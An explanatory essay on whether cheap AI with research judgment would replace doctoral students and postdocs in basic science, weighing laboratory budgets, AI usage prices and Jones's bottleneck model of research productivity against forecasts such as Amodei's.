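# Would cheap AI with research judgment replace PhD-level labour in basic science?

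## How a basic-science laboratory is staffed and what its labour costs

Basic science is research done to understand something, without a particular product in view. It made up 63 per cent of American universities' spending on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Conor Gowder, who writes for the nonprofit SSTI. A laboratory's principal investigator (PI) runs it, chooses its research questions and raises its money. Doctoral students and postdocs do much of the daily work. Postdocs have a PhD and hold temporary research jobs, often in the hope of a permanent post. "PhD-level labour" here means the research work of both groups, from reading and coding to experiments and writing.

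AI has already begun to take over parts of that work. According to the Japanese web series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the lives of biology researchers?"), it began with sorting literature, analysing data and drafting papers, which postdocs used to do themselves. A cheap AI that was also good at deciding what is worth doing might take over much more. Whether it would replace students and postdocs depends partly on what they do and partly on what they cost.

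### One project from question to paper

The questionnaire for NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* gives an example of basic research in which a scientist studies human blood to find out what affects clotting. (NCSES is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation.) Suppose a PI suspects that a little-studied protein slows clotting, wins a grant to study it and gives the project to a second-year doctoral student. The student reads for some weeks, finds that two earlier groups disagreed, and proposes to measure clotting times with and without the protein. A postdoc who has used the same method elsewhere warns that it fails on frozen samples. A technician orders the reagents, prepares the blood and keeps the instruments running. The student does most of the experiments, repeating several because the early attempts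 go wrong, then writes the code to analyse the measurements and drafts the paper. The postdoc and the PI rewrite it, and all three argue about how to answer the journal's reviewers.

Under NCSES's definitions, a researcher designs an experiment, and a technician runs it and helps to analyse the results. Technicians' work includes programming and data analysis as well as handling samples. NCSES asks universities to classify people by the work they do rather than by their degrees, so a student can count as a researcher, a technician or support staff.

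Most of the hours in the clotting project go into execution, which means carrying out a research plan once someone has chosen the question and the method. Fewer hours require research-grade judgment, which is the ability to choose promising questions, pick suitable methods, notice wrong results and know when to stop. For example, blood might clot faster in every batch the student measured on a Monday. The code runs without errors and the difference passes a statistical test. Someone with good judgment would ask how the blood was stored over the weekend before anyone wrote up the result as a discovery.

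A PhD student does a job and gets an education at the same time. The eCFR's *§ 200.400 Policy guide*, part of the online edition of the US federal regulations, requires universities to recognise "the dual role of students as both trainees and employees" when they charge research to government grants, and the same clause covers postdocs. In practice, two students working on the same experiment can have different formal status, depending on which funds pay their stipends. *Cost of a PhD graduate student in the SoM FY’27* (2026), a budget sheet for the medical school at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), sets out the consequences. A student on an ordinary research grant generates payroll charges like any other worker. A student on a federal training grant is not an employee under federal rules, so the university must take those charges off the grant and cover them from other funds.

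### Three questions that can have different answers

Economists call one input a substitute for another if a buyer needs less of the second as the first gets cheaper, and a complement if the second becomes more valuable. A robot that fills sample plates is a substitute for a technician's hours with a pipette. Cheap DNA sequencing is a complement to people who can interpret the sequences. AI could easily be both in one laboratory. It might replace the hours a student spends on code and make the student's hours at the bench more valuable by improving the experiments.

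"Will AI replace PhD students?" therefore combines at least three questions. One is whether AI can do the work, including the part that takes judgment.

Another is whether laboratories would buy AI in place of people. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks and gives a simple condition for handing one of them to a machine. Let *m* be the machine's output on the task and *µ* its cost, and let *H* be a person's output and *w* the wage. The machine is worth using when *m*/*µ* is at least as large as *H*/*w*, or, rearranged, when

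*mw* / *Hµ* ≥ 1.

An AI that does half as much good work per hour as a student, at a tenth of the cost, scores 5 and easily meets the condition. Two PIs might still apply the condition to the same AI and decide differently. If a training grant covers most of a student's stipend, *w* is small for the PI, and the student is hard to undercut. A PI may also want students for reasons the formula leaves out, since training scientists is arguably part of the purpose of the work. In the Japanese series, the choice is whether the PI will keep employing the same number of people or employ fewer and buy reagents.

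Cheap AI might not make science much faster. If the clotting project spends four months waiting for blood from donors with a rare condition, instant data analysis would barely shorten it. Collecting the blood is a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits how quickly the project can finish, however fast the other steps become.

These questions can have different answers. AI might do all of the student's analysis while the PI keeps hiring students to do bench work or to train them. Laboratories might cut staff and make discoveries at the same pace for less money. Or laboratories might keep all their staff and get more done.

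### What a student and a postdoc cost

OHSU puts the cost of one doctoral student at $57,678 for the year from July 2026. That covers a $41,110 stipend, $8,443 for health insurance, $7,500 for tuition and student fees, and $625 in payroll charges. Each dependant on the insurance can add another $4,200.

Tuition makes such figures hard to compare. OHSU charges research grants only a small minimum, equal to the price of one and a half credits a term for a student taking nine. The engineering school of the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) pays its students less but charges grants much more for their tuition. UAB's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) puts the cost of a doctoral student at $50,588 or more, of which $30,000 is stipend and $20,588 is tuition and health insurance. The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *GSRA Cost Estimates* lists tuition of $16,447 to $19,807 for a research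 assistant for two terms in 2025–26. The PI pays this tuition, but the student does not receive the money. Part of it is a transfer within the university, so a laboratory that hired one fewer student would save more than the university as a whole would.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, will pay no more for a graduate research assistant than the stipend of a new postdoc, currently $63,480 (*Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees*, 2026). Wages, benefits and tuition all count towards that limit, according to the University of Michigan's *NRSA Stipend Levels and GSRA Max*. NIH's own stipend for doctoral students on its training grants and fellowships is far lower, at $29,364. Oregon Health & Science University has to make up the difference of nearly $12,000 between that and its own stipend,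 and it may not use federal money to do so.

For postdocs, the NIH scale starts at the same $63,480 and rises to $77,076 after seven years. UAB's engineering school budgets a lower minimum salary of $56,400, which benefits at 26.3 per cent bring to $71,233. The University of Oklahoma's *FY26 Fringe Rates* lists a lower benefits rate for postdocs, 19 per cent. At these two rates, a postdoc on the NIH starting salary costs roughly $75,500 to $80,200 a year.

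Universities also pay overhead, or indirect costs, for buildings, power and administration. Across American universities, overhead equals about 29 per cent of direct research spending. Including overhead at that average rate, the OHSU student costs about $74,000 and a starting postdoc on the NIH scale costs $97,000 to $103,000. These figures are rough because universities do not charge overhead on everything. Wake Forest University's *ORSP Process for Budgeting for a Graduate Student*, for instance, excludes equipment and graduate tuition. The rate on a postdoc's salary is therefore likely to be higher than the average. If a PI leaves a postdoc position empty, the university does not save the whole amount, because it still has to heat the building.

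Postdocs are much cheaper in Japan than in the United States. The Japanese series reports a 2021 government survey in which the most common pay band was ¥350,000 to ¥400,000 a month, while 15 per cent of postdocs earned less than ¥200,000. The most common band is equivalent to ¥4.2–4.8 million a year, or $28,000 to $32,000 at 150 yen to the dollar, which is about half the NIH starting stipend. These figures are five years old and exclude benefits and overhead. If AI costs a Japanese laboratory the same as an American one, the case for replacing a postdoc with AI is much weaker in Japan.

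### Labour's share of research spending

People discussing AI and research often assume that labour makes up about two-thirds of the cost, but this share may not apply to basic science. Jones takes the figure from US and OECD sources, and the American survey he cites covers businesses. A company developing software or drugs spends its money differently from a university department, and little of its research is basic. Jones also warns that the remaining third includes buildings and materials that AI could not obviously replace.

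The university figure is lower. NCSES runs an annual census of American universities and colleges that spend at least $150,000 on research and development, and 95 per cent of the 925 it counted for fiscal 2024 replied. *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* puts salaries, wages and benefits at $51.5 billion out of $117.6 billion. The labour share, the fraction of research spending that goes to people, is therefore 44 per cent, up from 42 per cent in 2010.

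The two-thirds figure is much too high for the full cost of university research, but about right for the money a PI controls. Pay is 56 per cent of direct costs, the costs that universities charge to particular projects. Some of those direct costs are sums that one university passes on to a partner, which then spends part of them on its own staff. Without these sums, pay is 64 per cent of direct costs.

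All these percentages cover all project staff, from professors to technicians, so the share that goes to students and postdocs must be smaller. They also cover applied research and clinical trials, so the share for basic science alone could differ. But they leave out some labour costs, because NCSES counts tuition waivers as "other direct costs" rather than pay, and the wages of the university's accountants and cleaners are counted as overhead.

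Software purchases, at $249 million, are 0.2 per cent of the total. Spending on AI would fall under software or the computer fees in "other direct costs", and it could grow many times before it came close to payroll costs.

### A budget for one imaginary laboratory

None of these statistics separates desk work from bench work, the division that matters most for AI that cannot do physical work. An invented biology laboratory with a PI, two postdocs, four doctoral students and a technician can at least show the orders of magnitude. Each student costs the same as at OHSU, and each postdoc earns the NIH starting stipend plus benefits at UAB's rate. The grants pay for a quarter of the PI's time at the highest salary NIH will support. That cap is $228,000, according to *Salary Cap, Stipends, & Training Funds* from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. The technician earns an assumed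 $50,000. Benefits for the PI and the technician follow Oklahoma's general rate of 35 per cent.

The other items follow the national pattern, in which universities spend about 49 cents on other direct costs, 7 cents on equipment and half a cent on software for each dollar of pay. The table's "other" line excludes tuition because the students' cost already includes it.

The split of people's time is a guess. The PI works entirely at a desk, the postdocs spend half their time at a desk, the students spend 40 per cent of their time on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and the technician spends 10 per cent on records and data.

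| Thousands of dollars a year | Thinking and computer work | Bench work | Equipment and materials | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PI (a quarter of salary) | 77 | – | – | 77 |
| Two postdocs | 80 | 80 | – | 160 |
| Four doctoral students | 92 | 138 | – | 231 |
| Technician | 7 | 61 | – | 68 |
| Software | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Materials, services, travel | – | – | 235 | 235 |
| Equipment | – | – | 36 | 36 |
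| **Direct costs** | **259** | **279** | **271** | **809** |

The sums differ slightly because of rounding. Overhead at the national average adds about $232,000, for a total of a little over $1 million.

The direct costs fall into three nearly equal parts, partly because of the assumptions used. The students' and postdocs' thinking and computer work, excluding the PI's share, costs about $172,000, which is less than any of the three parts. If AI did all of that work for free, and the laboratory could somehow employ only the bench-working fraction of each person, direct costs would fall by 21 per cent. If the students spent 60 per cent of their time at a desk instead of 40, the saving would be 27 per cent.

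A theory group has a very different budget. If it has the same PI, postdocs and students, but no technician or bench, and spends $40,000 on travel and computing, the students and postdocs account for 77 per cent of direct costs. Nearly all of their research is thinking and computer work.

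## The argument that cheap AI would do this work and speed up science

The case for replacing students and postdocs with AI rests on the predictions that AI will take over most of their work and that science will speed up as a result. The economist Anton Korinek predicts which research jobs will disappear. Ariel Rosenfeld, a researcher who supervises students, explains why he might use AI in place of one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts how much AI could speed up biology.

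### Desk jobs before bench jobs

In February 2026 *Nature* published a feature called *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*. It ranked routine coding, data analysis and basic computation as most at risk. Students and postdocs do much of this work.

Korinek went further: he thinks even senior research posts are vulnerable if the work is mainly cognitive, Liu (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. He expected AI to affect mathematicians by 2027, which some mathematicians dispute. The technical part of his forecast came true early. By October 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks with tools such as a computer's files and programs) had solved several important open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among them. But Korinek's forecast was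 about jobs, and these solutions don't show that mathematicians are losing theirs.

According to Liu, technicians and junior researchers at the bench are safer for now because robotic laboratories still fail at many delicate tasks. On this view, a student's risk of being replaced depends on how much of their work is done at a computer, and seniority gives little protection. A theory group is therefore much more at risk than a biology laboratory.

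### Why AI might outpace a human researcher

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei envisions an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and controlling laboratory equipment. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the argument for faster science would also apply to a weaker AI that was only as good as a decent postdoc.

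A low price would matter even if the AI had no other advantage. A PI with four students has to ration their time, and many analyses that might find something are not worth a month of a student's work. If each analysis cost a few dollars, the PI could have the AI run all of them and look at the interesting results.

Speed shortens work in which each step depends on the last. In the clotting project, the student suspects the weekend storage, repeats the analysis without Monday's samples, finds a new oddity and has to think again. A faster student would help here much more than a second one would. Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. Scientists quoted in Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) already compare AI to "a very good graduate student" who replies in minutes instead of a week, though they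 were describing fairly routine jobs, such as brainstorming and searching the literature.

Running many copies of a model speeds up research when the steps are independent. Amodei argues that the computers used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it, which can work separately or together. Forty copies could each read ten papers on clotting in a single afternoon, while a university can't hire forty students for so short a time.

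A copy of an AI model also comes already trained. A new doctoral student spends weeks or months reading before doing useful work on the project, and a few years later takes those skills elsewhere, so the PI starts again with someone new. An AI developer pays to train a model once, and every laboratory that uses it benefits from the first day.

AI may also know more than any one scientist can. The economist Benjamin Jones, who devised the condition for handing a research task to a machine, had explained why this could be so valuable in an earlier paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009). Knowledge accumulates but people are born knowing nothing, so each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which means they need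 teams to do what one person used to do alone. Jones argues that each innovator then achieves less, which slows economic growth.

Jones tested the idea on a large dataset on individual inventors. Over time, inventors were older when they first invented something, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Basic scientists are a different group, but Jones noted in his 2005 working paper that his model could also explain why doctorates were getting longer and academics were collaborating more.

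An AI that has absorbed the literature would escape much of this burden. For example, one problem set by Chandra and colleagues is to calculate a quantity in the theory of black holes in four dimensions. The nearest published calculation is for five, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, avoiding errors at points where they are ill-behaved. One of the paper's authors took about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI, few other experts had both the physics and the numerical skills, and that those few would have needed several days. They doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. The best agents could attempt all of them, and most agents did about as well with web search switched off, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature.

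This is good evidence for breadth, at least in theoretical physics, but weaker evidence that breadth produces discoveries. Jones's model implies that a researcher who knows several fields should be able to combine them, but in these problems someone had already decided which combination was worth making.

### From faster researchers to faster biology

Amodei predicts that powerful AI, once it exists, could give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

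Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as better microscopes or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more, and that most other advances in biology and medicine would follow from them.

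He gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, so money was probably not the main constraint. Most did not depend on one another, so many researchers could have pursued them in parallel.

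These reasons are suggestive, but they all rely on past successes. People who make one major discovery get better laboratories and students, which could help them make the next. In 1990, before CRISPR's usefulness looked obvious, a biologist would have seen it among thousands of other bacterial curiosities. Nobody has counted how many of those would have led nowhere, but if most would have, a cleverer researcher would still need many experiments to find the right one. Amodei also runs a company that sells the product he is forecasting, but he calls the figure a guess and explains how it could be wrong.

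He limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments can take months, and scientists have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things they cannot deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would mean at least a hundredfold speed-up, but the longer period leaves time for slow experiments.

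Amodei's "virtual biologist" can control robots or tell people which experiments to run, "as a Principal Investigator would to their graduate students". In this comparison, the AI replaces the investigator, while students still do the bench work. If AI proposed ten times as many good experiments, laboratories without capable robots might need more people to carry them out. Amodei's forecast therefore supports faster science much more directly than it supports smaller laboratories.

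Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect AI to make science more productive even without full automation, by helping scientists search through large numbers of possible combinations. Of the scientists surveyed in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 per cent thought AI would raise the rate of discovery in their field, and the reason they gave most often was that they would finish research tasks faster. However, the respondents had all enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academics, so sceptics are probably under-represented, and all three of the paper's authors have ties to OpenAI.

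### How cheap the AI is

Each of Chandra and colleagues' 50 calculations would typically take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model they tested, cost $116 for all 50, or $2.33 a problem. A doctoral student at OHSU costs about $251 for each of 230 working days a year. On a problem that takes a full day, even a student as fast as the world expert would cost about 108 times as much as the model.

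Larger tasks cost more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on physics research from beginning to end. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, averaged $26.91 and about an hour and 45 minutes per task. Half the tasks cost no more than $15.24, but one in twenty cost more than $90.

The price of a result should also include the failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. The model settled two. The other 66 attempts used the full $300 without a result, so failures added about $9,900 to the cost of each success. That is roughly what an OHSU student cost for two months. Many would call that a bargain for settling an open conjecture, but it is thousands of times the price of a physics calculation.

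OpenAI, where researchers use AI all day, is at the high end of use. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or $552,000 over 230 working days.

| Use of AI | Price | One per working day for a year | Equivalent in OHSU students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A calculation in *TheoPhysEval* | $2.33 | $535 | 0.01 |
| A research task in *FrontierPhysics* | $26.91 | $6,189 | 0.1 |
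| A failed attempt in *FrontierMath Erdős* | $300 | $69,000 | 1.2 |
| A day's use by OpenAI's median researcher | $2,400 | $552,000 | 9.6 |

The daily costs in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, so whether AI is cheap depends on what it is doing. Under Jones's condition, an AI that costs $2.33 a day is worth using if it does 1 per cent as much good work as a student. An AI that costs $2,400 a day has to do nearly ten times as much good work as a student.

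It is hard to infer the cost of replacing a researcher from the OpenAI figure, because the researcher is still employed and the AI's cost comes on top of a salary. OpenAI also supplies its own AI, so list prices probably overstate what the usage costs the company, and its staff have little reason to economise. A university might also pay less than list price. Chandra and colleagues ran one model, GLM 5.3, on a subscription that cost $180, when the same usage would have cost $683 at list prices. The OpenAI figure does show that people with easy access to AI can find uses for far more than a few dollars' worth a day.

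The price of a given level of ability matters more than the price of the newest model. If it fell tenfold, the OpenAI researcher's usage would cost $55,200 a year, slightly less than the OHSU student costs. *FrontierPhysics* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $10.35 per task at its highest setting and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.33, which is weak evidence of such a fall. The two models may differ in ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost only $2.79 at a lower setting. Even if the price of a given level of ability falls, a PI who switches to the best model each time one comes out may still face a larger bill.

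Spending more on AI also does not improve results proportionally. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement, then measured how far agents got as they spent more. In these preliminary runs, people became better value than agents above a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Below that budget, the better agents beat people.

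METR's explanation is that agents may find only certain kinds of improvement. They would find those quickly and then run out, so a second copy would mostly repeat the work of the first. This would weaken the argument from millions of copies. However, the evidence comes from one task in AI research, with models older than GPT-6 Astra, and METR expects the crossover to disappear eventually. METR also valued people's time at $150 an hour, whereas the OHSU student costs about $31. At that rate, a student as skilled as the contest's regular contributors would overtake the agents much sooner, though few students are that skilled.

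### The PI's time

These prices exclude the PI's time. Someone has to turn a vague suspicion into a question that an AI can answer, and then read the answer closely enough to trust it. At NIH's salary cap, including benefits, a PI's time costs about $167 an hour. Half an hour of it raises the cost of a $2.33 calculation to $86, with the PI's time making up 97 per cent of the total.

Students also need supervision. With an hour of the PI's time each week, the OHSU student costs $284 a day. If the student and the AI could both finish the problem within a day, the AI would be cheaper unless it took more than about an hour and forty minutes of the PI's time. But most students would need much longer than the world expert. If the problem took a student a week, the AI would be cheaper unless it took more than eight hours of the PI's time. On self-contained calculations, the AI is therefore cheaper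 with almost any reasonable amount of supervision.

The benefit of using AI shrinks on harder work. Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise.

The PI's time also limits how many copies of the AI are useful. If each calculation needs half an hour of supervision, a PI who did nothing else could supervise 16 a day, and the AI would cost $37 for all 16. Making it cheaper would hardly matter. For the PI to get through hundreds a day, the AI would have to choose good questions and catch its own mistakes, so the argument depends on research-grade judgment as well as a low price.

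### Slow returns and short grants

Rosenfeld's essay "Why I may 'hire' AI instead of a graduate student" appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. A colleague's reply, *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge* (2026), quotes his concession that students are "invaluable" in the long run. But he writes that "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns".

For a PI, how much this matters depends on the length of the grant. Suppose a student does 20 per cent of a trained researcher's work in the first year, 50 per cent in the second, 100 per cent in the third, 130 per cent in the fourth and 150 per cent in the fifth. (These figures are invented, but most supervisors would recognise the pattern.) Over five years the PI pays $288,390 for 4.5 years' worth of trained work, or about $64,000 for each. On a three-year grant the PI pays $173,034 for 1.7 years' worth, or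 about $102,000 for each. With the same student and stipend, the shorter grant makes the work nearly 60 per cent more expensive. A PI who must show results within 18 months to win a renewal gets even less trained work for the money.

Rosenfeld's concession therefore makes his argument depend partly on how funders behave, because the slow start would matter much less with seven-year grants. The concession also makes the argument more plausible as a prediction, since a PI could believe that students are worth more than AI in the long run and still not hire a student.

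AI's progress strengthens Rosenfeld's case. A student who starts now will do their best work in four or five years, and the PI will compare it with the AI available then. If AI keeps improving, waiting for the student to mature looks less attractive each year. But much of a student's value appears after the doctorate, in someone else's laboratory, so the PI who funded the slow early years gets nothing back. The colleague who wrote the reply knew Rosenfeld early in his career and points out that the same calculation would have made him look like a poor investment.

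## The argument that other bottlenecks would limit the gain

Amodei's forecast allows for bottlenecks, and he limits the speed-up in biology to tenfold partly because cells take time to grow. Other writers think the limits are much tighter. Some point to experiments, which take time and money however clever the person planning them. Others worry that scientists publish more papers than anyone can read.

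Dario Amodei points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He proposes asking, in the same way, how much extra intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same. Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper, which sets out the condition for handing a task to a machine, opens with this proposal. Jones then builds a model to answer Amodei's question.

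### Research as a set of necessary tasks

Jones starts from an outcome that someone wants to improve. It can be narrow, such as working out the structure of one protein, or broad, such as helping people live longer. Improving it takes many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines to make as much progress as possible.

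The gain from better machines then depends on the share of tasks they can do, on how much they get done per dollar, and on how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones calls this last quantity θ (theta), and it measures the strength of the bottlenecks. In his model,

progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ),

where *r* is the output on each task. The value of θ decides what kind of average this is. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, at 0 the geometric mean and at −1 the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest value counts.

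Suppose the clotting project had two tasks, experiments and analysis, each with an output of 1, and AI raised the output of analysis to 100. The ordinary mean would rise to 50.5 and the geometric mean to 10, but the harmonic mean would reach only 1.98. Even infinite output from analysis would bring the harmonic mean only to 2. Jones (2026) summarised this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

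The laboratory can improve on that by moving money from analysis to experiments. If each task took half the budget and analysis became free, the PI could spend everything on experiments and run twice as many. The harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4, so progress would be four times as fast. If extra analysis could not make up for missing experiments at all, progress would only double.

The same reasoning works for any budget. If tasks that take a share *c* of spending become free, progress rises by a factor of

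(1 − *c*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

*b* is one-half when θ = −1 and 1 when proportions are fixed. In the model, an infinitely clever machine has the same effect as a free one, because the laboratory gets unlimited output per dollar from either.

### How far infinitely good machines would go

In most of his examples, Jones assumes that θ = −1 and that machines and other non-labour inputs take one-third of spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a particle accelerator or a building, so Jones also considers an AI that covers only half of those tasks, which would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

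The ceiling rises once machines also take over tasks that people do now. Progress could be at most 4 times as fast if people kept 75 per cent of their present tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if they kept 10 per cent. The last column of the table follows from Jones's formula but is not in his paper.

| Tasks that infinitely good machines do | Share of spending that becomes free | Speed-up at θ = −1 | Speed-up with fixed proportions |
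|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 17% | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 33% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All of those and 25% of people's tasks | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| All of those and 90% of people's tasks | 93% | 225 | 15 |

Jones's figure of one-third fits businesses better than American universities, where 56 per cent of research money goes on things other than pay. Using 56 per cent instead would raise the gain from 2.25 to about 5.2, but only if reagents, buildings and administration also became free.

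The range of tasks that AI can do matters more here than how well it does them. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, the same figure that Amodei gives for biology. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks before that was possible, however clever it was. If it took over 60 per cent, machines would have to be roughly 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it took over 80 per cent, roughly 10 times. Amodei's forecast is therefore possible under Jones's model, and much of their disagreement is about how many of a biologist's tasks AI can do.

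A speed-up far below tenfold could still matter a great deal. Jones considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, which is about what a 1.44-fold speed-up would produce. If the higher rate lasted 150 years, people would be around 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at 1.8 per cent.

### The same formula for a laboratory

The figures below apply Jones's formula to laboratory budgets, which Jones himself did not do. Thinking and computer work took about 30 per cent of direct costs in the imaginary biology laboratory and about 90 per cent in the theory group. The table shows how much faster each group would progress if AI did all of that work for free, or only the students' and postdocs' share, and the group spent the savings on its other tasks.

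| Work that becomes free | Share of direct costs | Fixed proportions | θ = −1 | θ = −½ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology: students' and postdocs' desk work | 21% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Biology: everyone's desk work | 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Theory: students' and postdocs' work | 77% | 4.3 | 19 | 82 |
| Theory: everyone's work | 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With fixed proportions, the biology laboratory gains only what the saved money can buy. At θ = −1, it also gets more out of each experiment. For instance, the AI could analyse every clotting measurement in hundreds of ways and use the results to choose a better next experiment.

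The estimated gains for biology are probably too high. They depend on the PI being able to move half a student's salary to bench work, but a PI can't employ half a student. They also depend on the PI being able to buy more of whatever is scarce. If the clotting project is held up by a shortage of blood from donors with a rare condition, the PI may not find more donors even with a larger budget.

A thousandfold gain in theoretical work is even harder to believe. A group with unlimited calculations will run short of something else, such as good questions or people to check the answers. Finding questions and checking answers take up almost none of the present budget, but they could become the new bottleneck. Jones's model also treats progress as proportional to spending, whereas METR's agents achieved less improvement with each extra dollar.

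### How little anyone knows about θ

The best direct estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, as Jones points out, they used differences between researchers, not between machines. How well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one may have little to do with how well extra analysis makes up for missing experiments.

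Jones also argues from history. He sees no sign that economics advances ten times as fast as it did before statistical software, even though analysing data is a large part of economists' work and the software takes seconds to do a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. In his 2026 talk he makes the same point about the whole economy. Over about 50 years, the number of computer calculations per dollar rose about 10^17-fold, while overall productivity roughly tripled.

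This is good evidence that θ is not far above zero, because gains on that scale would then have outweighed everything else. But it can't show that θ is −1. Even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling, a millionfold improvement in tasks that took 5 per cent of spending would only double the rate of progress. A small share of spending therefore explains the disappointing results just as well as a strong bottleneck does.

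Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* looks at the same problem in AI research, where progress depends on both ideas and computing power for experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, knows of no good estimate of how far one can replace the other. For comparison, it cites an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This is equivalent to a θ of about −0.43, a weaker bottleneck than Jones's. At that value, progress would be 3.3 times as fast in the biology laboratory with free desk work, and more than 2,000 times as fast in the theory group. However, manufacturing may be a poor guide to either kind of research.

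For a biology laboratory, θ matters less than it first appears, because free desk work gives a speed-up of 1.4 to 3.3 times across all these values, well short of tenfold. For theory, the speed-up ranges from 10 to more than 2,000 times across the same values, so the model hardly constrains the forecast.

### Ways round a bottleneck

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that these bottlenecks will hold intelligence back at first. But he expects intelligence to find more and more ways round them over time, although some, such as the laws of physics, will remain.

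Amodei has since become more specific about drugs, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many of the slow, expensive experiments that drug testing now needs. It might predict whether a drug is toxic without tests on several animal species, or narrow down the doses that a trial has to try.

In Jones's terms, a good simulation turns an experiment into desk work and so increases *c*. If AI did the students' and postdocs' desk work in the biology laboratory, and simulation replaced half the bench work and half the spending on materials and equipment, about 55 per cent of direct costs would disappear. Progress would be 2.2 times as fast with fixed proportions and 5 times as fast at θ = −1, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 times if AI did only the desk work. Making AI better at desk work could not produce the larger gains, because the formula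 already treats that work as free and unlimited.

AlphaFold, an AI trained on known protein structures, can predict others without the costly experiments that biologists used to need. This removes the bottleneck almost completely for someone who only wants a structure, but Jones points out that someone who wants a cancer drug still has a long series of experiments to do after learning the protein's shape. In the clotting project, a predicted structure might suggest where the protein binds, but the student would still have to measure whether it slows clotting. Simulation also needs training data, which is scarce for little-studied proteins.

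Some bottlenecks are rules that people could change. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and expects AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that drug trials are a bottleneck, but call this the "starting point" of the discussion and complain that people treat it as the end. They ask whether trials could be faster and what the obstacles are to testing by computer. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, the share of research tasks that AI can take over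 will grow more slowly than one would expect from its test scores.

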